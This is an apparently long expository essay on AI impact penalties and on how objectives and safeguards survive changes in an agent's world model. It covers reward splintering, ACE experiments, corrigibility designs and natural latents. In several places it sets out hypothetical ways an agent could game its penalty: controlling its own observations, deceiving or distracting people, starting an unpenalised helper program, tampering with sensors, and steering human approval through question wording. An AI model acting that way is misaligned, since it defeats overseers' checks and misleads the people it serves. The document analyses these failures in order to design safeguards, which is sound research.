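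Turner judged at the time that attainable utility was representation-agnostic. The version he had in mind covered every computable goal that an agent could have over its history of actions and observations, with simpler goals counting for more. Because that formula contains no states, two models that predict the same observations give the same penalty, however differently they describe the world. Defining goals over percepts provides this protection, but it also lets the agent cheat by controlling what it observes. Turner described one way to do this, in which the agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it suitable observations. Its apparent ability to attain each goal then stays the same, whatever else it does.

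In 2019 he argued that people's own sense of impact doesn't depend on ontology either. He asked readers to imagine that they don't know what anything is made of but can still go about their day, and that they receive a $20,000 bonus. He predicted that the bonus would feel just as important to them as to someone who knows about atoms. On his account, an event feels important when it changes how well we can get what we want, and learning about quarks rarely affects that. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would matter to no one, even though it would change the state of the world enormously.

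Turner's other evidence came from ontological crises, such as concluding that love can't exist because there are only particles. If impact were a fixed function of the state of the world, a crisis shouldn't affect it. If people's sense of impact depended on their ontology, not knowing about atoms should have affected their reaction to the bonus. His theory predicts that people in a crisis will be very unsure what matters, because they don't know whether there is anything left to want. He reported that this had happened to him, and that his sense of impact returned to normal when the crisis ended.

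The bonus example fits the theorem well. Someone who learns about atoms keeps the concepts of money, rent and holidays, with the same connections between them, so the new picture maps onto the old one. Turner acknowledged that the ontology must at least be able to represent what a person cares about. The example therefore supports independence from details that don't matter to the person's goals, but it gives no reason to expect that independence when the concepts in those goals break down.

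The account of crises is less reassuring for designers, because if felt impact becomes uncertain exactly when values do, people lose their sense of what is dangerous and what is good at the same time. An agent would have the same problem if its objective and auxiliary goals used the same failing concepts. Turner's evidence is also introspective, and other people may react differently.

### Ghosts, and goals that refer to nothing

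Turner made this argument in the post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. In the comments, alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a sharper objection, that people's utility depends on variables in their world models, which may not correspond to anything real. Some people believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. An AI that tries to preserve these people's ability to get what they want could preserve their ability to believe that the ghosts are happy, but then it can satisfy the penalty by deceiving them. It could instead preserve their ability to make the ghosts happy, but there are no ghosts, so it is unclear how any action would affect that ability.

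Turner agreed and added the case of a person who is about to drive off a cliff and will realise it if they keep thinking. The realisation would lower their estimate of what they can attain, so an AI that protects the estimate would have an incentive to distract them. He conceded that the formal definitions weren't good enough to use as an explicit objective. The practical method is meant to avoid this problem by measuring the AI's own ability to attain goals and penalising actions that would take power away from people. An AI with this penalty would at least not obstruct people, though it wouldn't go out of its way to help them.

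Basing the penalty on the agent's own abilities removes the need to model what people believe, but the agent's goals can still refer to things that its new model doesn't contain. Suppose one of its auxiliary goals refers to a substance missing from the new model, and the agent treats the goal as unattainable. That goal then adds zero to the penalty whatever the agent does. In the scaled formula it also adds zero to the denominator, so the penalty becomes an average over the goals that still refer to something. This failure is fairly mild while most of the goals remain, but if none do, the formula divides zero by zero.

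Kaj Sotala, another commenter, was more optimistic about people. He suggested that they form concepts to satisfy more basic needs, and can rebuild those concepts when they fail. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, however high. Aeroplanes made that concept unworkable, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Lawmakers could judge the new rule by whether it served people's other interests. Turner found it hard to see how this would work in a crisis where the basic values seem undefined. Sotala replied that most crises don't affect these values, because they are feelings, such as being safe or loved. An agent with a list of auxiliary rewards has no deeper needs to guide it in rebuilding its concepts, unless its designers supply them.

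### When the measure survives but its purpose does not

Designers use attainable utility only because, in typical situations, an agent that leaves its attainable utility alone gains little power and causes few side effects. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman claimed that this doesn't hold in more general situations, where the penalty formula still has a clear value but keeping that value low no longer keeps the agent harmless. They treated this problem, which an exact proof can't address, as a case of what Armstrong calls splintering, in which a concept that worked in one world model breaks down in another.

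For example, suppose an agent learns to start a second program that pursues the task without any penalty. The program takes over a region's steelworks but leaves the first agent's options as they were. The auxiliary values describe what the first agent could attain, so they barely change and the penalty stays near zero. The auxiliary goals have not changed meaning. The designers had assumed that any large effect on the world would change what the agent itself could attain, and the new action makes that assumption false.

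In 2018, Turner gave reasons to expect a strong link between harm and attainable utility. Actions that gain power help with many goals, so a penalty over many goals should register them even if people care about none of those goals. The theorem gives this limited support, because it guarantees that the penalty keeps its old value only for actions that have an old counterpart. For a new kind of action, designers need a separate reason to believe that harm and attainable utility are still linked.

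### What the experiments kept fixed

The experiments give some support to Turner's expectation, but they don't test it under a change of ontology. Turner and colleagues used 30 random auxiliary goals by default in their small gridworlds, and found that five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Their planning agent avoided the side effect in all five worlds, while relative reachability did so in three. They attributed most of the difference to the choice of baseline and to counting gains as well as losses, and expected relative reachability to pass every test with those changes. The planning agents had perfect, unchanging models of their worlds.

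In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game whose levels have billions of states. The auxiliary values would have been far too slow to learn if each state had its own random reward. Instead, the researchers had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an encoder on what it saw. An encoder is a network that compresses its input, here a picture of the game, into a few numbers. In the main experiments it produced a single number, which was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could attain that reward, and the last 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty.

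On an easy task that involved adding patterns to the world, the penalised agent caused 27.8% of the side effects of an agent without a penalty. When the task was to remove patterns, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. In a harder world where new cells appeared at random, the penalised agent caused 39% of the side effects of the unpenalised agent and earned 11% more reward.

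The encoder and the network that estimated the auxiliary values stayed fixed throughout the penalised training. The auxiliary reward came from shrunken images of the screen, while all other learning used the game's internal description of its state. A change in how the agent represented its task would therefore not have altered the auxiliary reward. This arrangement keeps the objective and the safeguard partly separate, although the researchers did not present it as a safety measure.

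The closest the researchers came to varying the penalty's concepts was to replace the encoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels. In the world with randomly appearing cells, this version still prevented 48% of the side effects, compared with 61% for the encoder. In the task of removing patterns, it prevented almost none. Encoders that produced more numbers generally led to more side effects, apparently because the resulting goals were harder to learn. The researchers trained these agents separately, so the comparisons don't show what happens to one agent when its encoder changes. But they suggest that in practice a learned penalty depends a good deal on how it represents the world, even if the ideal version doesn't.

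### Attainable utility over beliefs

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts attainable utility to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. The penalty is one part of a design for corrigible agents, meaning agents that accept correction and shutdown. The agent's overall utility is a weighted sum of five terms. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The low-impact term is minus

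(1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|,

where the uᵢ are k auxiliary functions with values between 0 and 1. The agent's probabilities over states are b before it acts and b′ afterwards. Nayebi assumes that the null action leaves the state as it is, so b also serves as the baseline. In this one-step version, each uᵢ scores the state itself instead of the best total the agent could later attain. Designers can build future options into the score, as Nayebi does with a function that is 1 when the off-switch works.

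The set of states and the simulator that returns the next state for each action are fixed from the start. Learning moves probability between states but never adds or replaces states. If a new model mapped exactly onto the old one, and designers carried each uᵢ over, the averages in the formula would stay the same. Nayebi doesn't consider a change of states without such a map.

The guarantees do allow for errors in what the agent has learned. In the one-step case, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has a forbidden impact is at most

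C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where ε_ctrl measures how far the agent's planning falls short of the best possible. The constant C is smaller when the designers leave wider safety margins between the weights. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem uses ε_model, the largest error in the overall utility for any possible history. An average error measured on training data doesn't limit that maximum, particularly after the agent's concepts change. If the three safety margins are all 1, then C is 3, and the bound exceeds 100% once ε_model is above about 0.083. Beyond that point, the theorem guarantees nothing.

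Four of the five terms depend on the set of states. The off-switch and low-impact terms average over this set, the task reward is a function of it, and a message is true only if it correctly describes the state and the agent's observation. One bad change of ontology could therefore damage the objective and three safeguards together. The fifth term, for waiting, depends only on which action the agent chooses.

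That term also has the highest priority, so it could hold when the others fail. Suppose the other four terms take arbitrary values within their allowed ranges. Call the weights α₁ to α₅, and let B be the largest size of the task reward. Waiting still beats acting without approval if

2α₁ > α₂ + 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅.

This condition is slightly stricter than Nayebi's, which leaves out α₂, but designers could satisfy it by raising α₁. The agent would then keep asking for permission after its other concepts had failed. People would have to judge its requests without relying on its honesty, since the truthfulness term might also have failed.

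For language models, Nayebi suggests calculating the low-impact term from distances between the model's internal activations, which takes a single pass through the network. The term's guarantee assumes a fixed set of states. Activations are not a fixed set, and retraining can change what they represent, so using them would give up that assumption unless developers checked after each update that the distances still measured the same effects.

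## Sorting red cubes from blue eggs: noticing that a definition has become ambiguous

The proof for attainable utility assumes that every state in the new model has a counterpart in the old one. When some states have none, an agent may find several reasonable ways to carry an old definition over to the new model. In 2020 Armstrong proposed that agents should look for cases where a concept has splintered in this way and treat them as a warning. He illustrated this with a sorting task borrowed from Yudkowsky, in which a factory handles two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and stay dark at night. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow.

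### Restating a reward in new features

Armstrong describes a model as having three parts, M = (F, E, Q). F is the set of features, such as colour or mass. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is meant to hold. For Newtonian mechanics, E leaves out extreme speeds and energies. Q gives the probability of some features given others. A simple model of the factory has two features, red and smooth. Its environments contain only rubes and bleggs, and under Q, an object is red exactly when it is smooth.

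A new model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) is a refinement of M if it covers everything M covered and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. Armstrong defines "covers" precisely using a map q from some of the new environments, E*₀, to the old ones. Every old environment must have at least one new counterpart. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, while the van der Waals equation adds the volume of the molecules, which q ignores. In the factory, a refined model might add shape and glow, which q also ignores.

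The agent then has to restate its old reward R in the new features. A new reward R* is a valid re-expression (Armstrong's word is "refactoring") if

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

Suppose R counts red objects. In the new model, counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects would also be valid, because each picks out exactly the rubes. Any weighted sum of the four counts would also be valid if the weights add up to 1. In one of Armstrong's examples, the weights are 1 for cubes, 0.5 each for smooth objects and dark objects, and -1 for red objects. This reward penalises redness, yet it still gives 1 for every rube and 0 for every blegg.

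Then a red cube with fur arrives, which doesn't glow.

| Reward | Rube | Blegg | Furred red cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count red objects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count smooth objects | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cubes + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | ½ |

No environment in the old model contained such an object, so q gives no guidance. Valid re-expressions can differ only in situations like this one. In the dust example, every new state had an old counterpart, so each goal had only one re-expression. De Blanc's translation would give the cube a blend of old values, whereas Armstrong wants the agent to notice that the re-expressions differ.

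### Why the re-expression has to be natural

Armstrong shows that the simplest definition of a splintered reward, that two valid re-expressions of it disagree, is useless. Suppose the new object is an ordinary rube, identical to the others in every feature. "Count red objects" and "count red objects except that one" agree on all the training data but disagree about the new rube. By this definition, the reward would splinter as soon as anything happened after training, even if the same objects just sat there for a few more seconds. Armstrong compares the rule with the exception to "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

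He therefore compares only natural re-expressions, which match the old reward at least approximately and have a simple definition in the new features. A refinement splinters a reward if it leaves no natural re-expression or more than one. "Red" and "smooth" are equally simple, so the furred cube splinters the reward. The rule with an exception for one rube is too complicated to count as a natural re-expression.

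The definition now depends heavily on what "simple" means, and Armstrong admits to using "weaselly terms". He suggests measuring simplicity by the length of a program, and treating splintering as a matter of degree. But a program's length depends on which features the agent already has. He notes that it matters a lot whether a new feature is temperature or divergence from a standard temperature. If an agent's features included "red, except for that one", the odd rule would have the shorter program. An ontology shift changes the features, so it can also change which ambiguities the agent can notice.

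Sometimes the unnatural reading is correct. A commenter imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave them there, although no simple rule about colour or shape would exempt them. The commenter thought deferring to people could solve this, if the robot tracked enough features to recognise that the situation was special.

### A goal and a penalty in the same factory

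Armstrong's definitions concern rewards, but an impact penalty is also a function of features and can splinter in the same way. In an invented example, a robot crushes rubes for their palladium and earns 2 points for each. The designers want to keep the bleggs, so the robot incurs a penalty of 3 for each blegg it crushes that would have survived if the robot had done nothing. The penalty's weight λ is 1. The old model identifies rubes as red and bleggs as blue. After refining its model, the robot finds the furred red cube on a storage shelf.

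| Feature that identifies both types | Task value of crushing | Penalty | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Surface | 0 | 3 | −3 |

If the robot classifies by colour, it crushes the cube. If the designers would have called anything furry a blegg, the objective and the penalty both misclassify the cube, and the robot has destroyed something they wanted to keep. The two terms fail together only if the robot uses colour to resolve both ambiguities. If the objective used colour and the penalty used surface, crushing the cube would score −1 and the robot would leave it alone. But whatever makes an agent prefer colour in one term will probably make it prefer colour in the other.

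Suppose instead that the penalty covers anything crushed on the storage shelf, whatever its type. In training, rubes and bleggs were equally common on the shelf and on the conveyor belt, so position did not indicate type, and the penalty remains unambiguous here. Crushing the cube now scores −1 if type is judged by colour and −3 if it is judged by surface, so the robot leaves the cube alone either way. The penalty still works even though the objective has splintered. However, this safeguard is cruder because it would not protect a furred cube on the belt.

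Armstrong also suggested a safeguard that resembles an impact penalty. It adds a term such as log Q(e) to the reward, so that situations unlike the training data score badly. If an AI had learned to tell happy and sad people apart, for example, the term was meant to stop it from replacing people with cheerful robots. He thought this version was almost certainly too restrictive, because even the date moves outside its training range. In the factory, it could also give the robot a reason to crush the furred cube. The cube did not appear in training, so any situation that contains it scores very badly, and crushing it makes the factory look normal again and raises the score.

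### Ambiguity as an alarm

Armstrong's main proposal is that an agent should become cautious when its reward splinters, and very cautious when it splinters badly. A follow-up article of his, *Reward splintering for AI design*, gives a way to measure this. Each candidate reward r gets a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d is its distance from the labelled training rewards and c is its complexity. Let m(r) be the highest expected value the agent could achieve if it pursued r alone. The measure is

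Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r).

This measure compares what the agent could achieve by pursuing each candidate reward separately with what it could achieve by pursuing their weighted mixture. It is never negative, because no policy can score higher on a candidate than the policy optimized for that candidate. If the measure exceeds a chosen threshold, the agent treats its reward as splintered.

For the robot with the colour-based penalty, we give each row of the table a weight of ½. The robot's best score is 2 by colour, from crushing the cube, and 0 by surface, from leaving it. The average of these best scores is 1. In the mixture, crushing the cube scores −0.5, so the best score is 0, from leaving it. The measure is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, compared with 0 for an ordinary rube.

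The alarm works here only if the designers apply it to the whole penalised objective. The measure is 0 for the objective alone, because crushing the cube is worth 2 or 0 and so is never worse than leaving it. It is also 0 for the penalty alone, because leaving the cube is never worse than crushing it. The conflict appears when the two are added. With the shelf penalty, the measure is 0 even for the sum. This is appropriate because the robot should leave the cube on either reading, so it doesn't need to ask.

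Once the robot detects that a definition has become ambiguous, it can judge each action by its lowest score on any reading. Crushing then scores −3 and leaving scores 0, so it leaves the cube. Armstrong argued that other cautious designs lack a good guide to when to be cautious. This robot keeps crushing ordinary rubes and holds back only when the readings disagree. It can also ask a person whether a furry red cube is a rube or a blegg. The answer settles both terms at once, so in this case the shared concept that could have caused a joint failure makes the ambiguity easier to resolve.

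*Reward splintering for AI design* also describes changes that should not trigger the alarm. Suppose an AI earns a reward when people click a button to report that they are happy with a conversation. It then learns to recognise smiles, and finds that people in its training data who smiled almost always clicked. The reward could now refer to clicks or to smiles, but no alarm is needed as long as pursuing one also achieves the other. The reward splinters once the AI meets people who smile and leave without answering, or who are bored and click at random. Further learning can also repair a splintered reward. For example, an AI with separate goals of making people happy and enforcing the law may discover that its programmers approve of both, and use their approval to settle conflicts between the two goals.

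Asking people is less reliable if the AI can predict which reward each wording of a question will lead them to endorse, because it can then in effect choose its own reward and get people to approve it. Designers could label some questions as manipulative and train the AI to avoid them, but a sufficiently capable AI could predict and steer those labels too. Armstrong concluded that people would then have nothing left to teach the AI, and that it would have to extend its values by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

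The alarm also depends on what the agent compares its new model with. Suppose a robot that perceives only colour moves from training, where every red object is a cube, to a warehouse where shape and colour vary independently. It keeps counting red objects and sees no ambiguity. When it later learns to perceive shape, it keeps the objective "count red objects" and again sees no ambiguity. Yet the training data left unclear whether people wanted red things or cubes. Armstrong therefore wants the agent to compare each new model directly with the training data, not with the previous model. Otherwise, an agent that updates in many small steps could settle on one reading of its objective, and of its penalty, without any step raising an alarm.

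### What commenters objected to

One commenter doubted Armstrong's implication that splintering and unfamiliar situations were the same problem. Suppose a classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs tells them apart by colour. It will misclassify a white cat, but its features and probabilities haven't changed. This is distribution shift, whereas in a refinement the system changes itself. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a method for one might also help with the other. The commenter replied that it matters for prevention, because designers would change the surroundings in one case and the learning system in the other. They agreed that the remedies afterwards might be much the same. Armstrong said he was mainly interested in remedies an agent could apply itself, ideally without being switched off.

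The same commenter pointed out that in many systems, from AIXI to most deep neural networks, the feature set F never changes, and all the learning happens in the numbers that determine Q. One can describe any system this way by choosing a large enough F at the start. Armstrong had partly anticipated this. He accepted that one can always redescribe a change of concepts as ordinary Bayesian learning afterwards, but thought this misleading, because the difficulty is what to do about a feature the agent didn't have. AIXI would move smoothly from classical to quantum physics, so nothing in its calculations would mark the change as unusual. The commenter's point still limits the formalism, because for a neural network with a fixed structure, someone has to decide what counts as a feature before the definitions apply.

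The commenter also recommended defining rewards only over sensor readings and motor commands. Such rewards encourage an agent to manipulate its sensors, and Armstrong thought his alarm could help with this problem. In training, "the object is red" and "the detector reports red" always agree. An agent that represents both, and learns that one can be true without the other, would find its reward ambiguous and could stop to ask.

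Finally, the commenter warned that no measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous situation before it caused harm. Armstrong answered that detection was a matter of degree and would be one part of a process for handling ambiguity. That reasonably describes his aims, but if detection misses a case, the objective and penalty are as vulnerable as they would have been without it.

### Tests in a video game

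Armstrong's group later called the wider skill concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from one context to a more general one. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tests an algorithm for it, called ACE, in a simple video game. The player starts on the left and runs past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In testing, the coin could be anywhere.

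The researchers trained a standard agent for 200 million steps. The ACE agent then also explored 50 of the new levels without reward and compared images from them with its training images. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one picture for each and chose the coin, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps with that reward. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two candidates, with no human choice.

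| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard | 59.13% |
| Prudent, no human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE, one human choice | 71.70% |

The random agent gets so many coins because they often lie in its path. The ACE agent beat it by about 16 percentage points, and the standard agent beat it by less than 4. The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, but it still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The standard agent had no practice on the new levels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from resolving the ambiguity. Even so, the experiment directly demonstrates Armstrong's proposal that an agent should find the rival readings and then either hedge or ask.

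*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used the same game to test agents that had to decide when to ask for help. An agent trained with the coin on the right could request moves from an expert agent trained on the new levels. It decided when to ask using either one of five measures of how unsure it was about its next move or a separate detector for unusual scenes. Help improved results over 1,000 levels, but agents that used their own uncertainty mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when they had already passed the coin. Asking at random worked better than all five measures and about as well as the detector.

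To find out why, the researchers trained two more systems on the new levels to decide when to ask. One received the game's image, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the original agent's internal features, and asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent probably didn't represent the coin. If so, an alarm that compared readings of the goal in those features would have had nothing to compare. The ACE agent avoided this problem because it formed its candidate rewards from images of the game. Missing representations could be a worse problem for an impact penalty, because training an agent only on its task does little to make it represent the things the penalty protects.

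### How common the odd cases must be

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) gives the details of a version of ACE for classifying images and text. This version trains several classifiers, typically two, which must all match the labelled training data. It then finds the new, unlabelled examples on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those. In the factory, one classifier might learn to sort by colour and the other by surface.

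The method needs an estimate of the mix rate, the share of new examples on which the rival concepts differ. The researchers prove that the correct concepts achieve the lowest possible loss if the estimate is no higher than the true rate. If it is too high, the method pushes the classifiers to disagree on examples where the correct concepts agree. With 1,000 new objects and an estimate of 10%, the classifiers are pushed to disagree on about 100 objects. If only 10 are really odd, about 90 of those disagreements must be over ordinary rubes and bleggs.

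The experiments covered six datasets, with mix rates from 10% to 100% and three runs of each set-up. ACE with an estimated mix rate of 10% beat the other methods when the true rate was 10%, but did less well as the true rate rose. With an estimate of 50%, it beat the other methods when the true rate was 50% or higher, but performed poorly below that. DivDis, which Lee et al. introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, pushes the classifiers towards statistical independence, and did best at 50%. D-BAT, which maximises their disagreement, did best at 100%. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* also found such methods highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

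These results show that software can recover different interpretations that fit the same training labels, but an alarm for ambiguity would face a harder task. Armstrong's furred cube was one object among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, whereas at least one in ten new examples in the experiments was odd. If a robot must gather hundreds of furred cubes before it detects the ambiguity, it may already have crushed most of them. The researchers also used the true test labels to work out which classifier had learned which concept. None of these experiments included an impact penalty, so the warning that objectives and penalties can fail together still rests on a constructed example.

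There is some early evidence on Armstrong's idea of detecting manipulated sensors. Daniels and colleagues report that ACE was competitive with existing methods on a language-model benchmark for detecting tampered measurements, even though it had no access to the untrusted measurements.

### Descriptions that leave out the important feature

Armstrong still regards noticing as the valuable first step. In *Value generalisation 2* (2026), he breaks the human skill into noticing that a situation doesn't fit, finding the missing features, and weighing the concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at the weighing but weak at the first two steps, so an AI would reason well about a misleading description.

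Armstrong's example comes from the story that Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale, stupid fellow by the neck and arguing that he couldn't be human. The model recognised the allusion but insisted that the fellow was human, and never suggested that he might be a chicken. A commenter thought the test unfair because the model gets only a few words, whereas an onlooker sees the chicken. Armstrong agreed that engineers could fix this case by adding a system trained to describe scenes, but he expected the combination to fail on other cases.

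One informal prompt is weak evidence about what models can do, but it illustrates a risk for penalised agents. The objective and the penalty may both rely on the same description. If that description omits the feature that matters, both can produce wrong answers with high confidence and no sign of ambiguity.

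## Which concepts carry over to a better model

Many everyday concepts have survived better theories. In the nineteenth century, physicists established that heat is the disordered motion of molecules, but the same houses still counted as warm and people still wanted warm houses. Such cases are a good reason to expect an agent's objective and impact penalty to survive many improvements in its model too.

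### Heat, caloric and electricity

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that it consists of moving particles. He recommends that they value this motion as they had valued warmth, since it is what warmth was all along, instead of concluding that warmth doesn't exist and that they have nothing left to value. By default, if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y takes over X's role in the utility function.

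This is a recommendation, not a prediction about how minds behave. Yudkowsky notes that an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that came to care about moving particles. His argument appeals to the intuitions of people who are still undecided. An AI may not have those intuitions, so its designers can't assume it will transfer its values this way.

Some concepts are harder to rescue. If people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of fireplaces as one thing, it wouldn't be obvious which physical quantities they should value instead. Others might have believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and come to value the fluid. If they looked for the real thing most like caloric, they might choose electricity. Yudkowsky suggests that they could instead go back to their original feelings about warmth and start again from there.

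An agent that has only a written rule can't go back to what its designers meant by it. Suppose designers who believe in caloric build a heating robot. They reward it for caloric in a greenhouse and penalize it for caloric that reaches an ice store. The robot then learns better physics, and a nearest-match procedure replaces "caloric" with "electric charge" in both the reward and the penalty. The robot now electrically charges the greenhouse, and it incurs no penalty if its waste heat melts the ice. The reward and penalty would probably both have survived if the designers had defined them by temperature.

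### Two conditions on a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when a concept is certain to carry over. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as the air in two corners of a room. Each model explains these observations with latent variables, which are quantities that the agent infers instead of observing. A latent variable Λ (capital lambda, unrelated to the penalty's weight λ) is natural if it meets two conditions:

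1. **Mediation.** Λ accounts for all the dependence between the parts. Once the agent knows Λ, neither part tells it anything more about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
2. **Redundancy.** Each part alone is enough to work out Λ. For some functions f₁ and f₂, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

With two parts, redundancy means that the agent can leave out either one and still recover Λ. With more parts, the paper's definition requires each part to be enough on its own, which is stricter than being able to leave out any one of them. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die give nearly the same estimate of its bias as all 1,000, but one roll reveals very little. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

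Suppose Λ is a natural latent in the old model. Suppose also that the new model makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that its own latent variable Λ* satisfies mediation. Then, by the theorem, Λ is a function of Λ*. The value of Λ* therefore determines the value of the old concept, whatever entities the new model contains.

The exact case has a short proof. For any fixed value of Λ*, X₁ and X₂ are independent in the new model, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal in the old model, and therefore also in the new model, which makes the same predictions. Let p be the probability, at that value of Λ*, that they equal some particular value v. Because they are independent, the probability that the first equals v and the second doesn't is p(1 − p). This must be zero, so p is 0 or 1. Each value of Λ* therefore allows only one value of Λ.

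Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, for a concept that satisfies mediation, no condition weaker than redundancy would give this guarantee. A new model can use X₁ itself as its latent variable, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about X₁. It can use X₂ for the same reason. A concept that is a function of every permitted latent variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means.

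The theorem still holds if the conditions are only nearly true. Let H(Λ | Λ*) be the uncertainty about the old concept that remains once the agent knows the new latent variable. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Then

H(Λ | Λ*) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the error in the new model's mediation and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Λ that can remain after the agent has seen only one part.

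### A coin and a gas

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which face came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The majority face is almost redundant, because the two batches disagree less than 2% of the time, mostly when the coin is close to fair. If Carol sees only one batch, her average uncertainty about the other batch's majority is 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore implies that knowing the bias would leave her with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority face, and direct calculation gives about 0.04.

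A better model might represent the coin by its shape and weight distribution instead of its bias. If the flips are independent given those properties and the predictions stay the same, the bound of 0.12 bits still applies, so the concept "the face this coin favours" carries over.

More detailed concepts carry over less well. Suppose Carol divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bands and notes which band the share of heads falls in. The batches can now fall on different sides of nine boundaries instead of one, and the uncertainty rises from 0.058 to about 0.44 bits. For the exact bias, some uncertainty remains however often she flips the coin. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) considers two people who each see a long run of rolls of the same loaded die. The second run always adds about half a bit of information about the exact bias, because doubling the data halves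 the variance of the estimate, which gives ½ log₂ 2 = ½ bit.

Even a little noise rules out exact natural latents in many cases. In an example from *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026), two observers see the same random bit, except that 1% of the time a fresh random bit replaces the second observer's copy. They still share 0.955 bits of information, but there is no longer anything informative that both can work out with certainty, so only the approximate version of the theorem applies. It works well here because the first observer's bit is a natural latent with an error of only 0.045 bits. For continuous quantities with Gaussian noise, the errors are larger. When the two views are nearly identical, the best compromise between mediation and redundancy leaves an error of about a fifth of a bit in each. This favours penalties that use clear categories, such as "intact"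 and "broken", over penalties that depend on an exact measurement.

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's example from physics, though they argue for it informally. In a gas at equilibrium, any chunk with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, which provides redundancy. Chaotic motion destroys other links between distant chunks, so their detailed states are nearly independent given the temperature, which provides mediation. The position of one molecule is not redundant, because it can't be estimated from the air on the other side of the room.

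### Building both terms on natural latents

Suppose the heating robot's objective is to keep the greenhouse at 20 degrees, and its penalty is how many degrees warmer the ice store gets than if the robot had done nothing. If both temperatures are natural latents, any new model that meets the theorem's conditions determines both. The designers can then restate the objective and the penalty without changing the value of either, as they could when an exact map linked the two models.

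If the penalty instead depended on the positions of individual air molecules in the ice store, the theorem would guarantee only that the objective carries over. The robot might then go on heating the greenhouse after the penalty had failed. If both terms depended on such details, the theorem would guarantee neither. Either could still carry over, because a detail can survive a change of model without being a natural latent.

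Even when both terms use suitable concepts, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. The agent still has to find it and use it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents trying to communicate would still have "the hard work" of matching words to natural latents.

The bound is also an average over the situations that the models expect. If the uncertainty about a two-valued concept is 0.12 bits, the best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time across those situations. In the coin example, most of the errors occur with nearly fair coins. An agent that can choose its coin might choose a nearly fair one every time if errors would raise its score.

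People also care about things that are not redundant. A person's face and voice both give evidence of whether they are happy, but neither is conclusive. A penalty for making people unhappy therefore has a weaker guarantee than a penalty for making them cold.

### When the new model predicts something different

The theorem requires the old and new models to agree only about X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else, so the new model can still predict some things better, which is usually why an agent adopts it. For example, relativity and Newton's mechanics make almost the same predictions for slow objects, so concepts that are natural for slow objects can carry over even though the theories disagree about fast ones.

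Outside the area of agreement, the theorem guarantees nothing. Suppose the robot's penalty applies to any gas it heats above 100 degrees, and every gas it has encountered had the same temperature throughout. It then learns enough physics to build a fluorescent tube. In a working tube, the electrons are at around 10,000 degrees, while the atoms stay close to room temperature. The penalty has now splintered, because the robot's earlier experience gives no reason to apply it to one temperature rather than the other.

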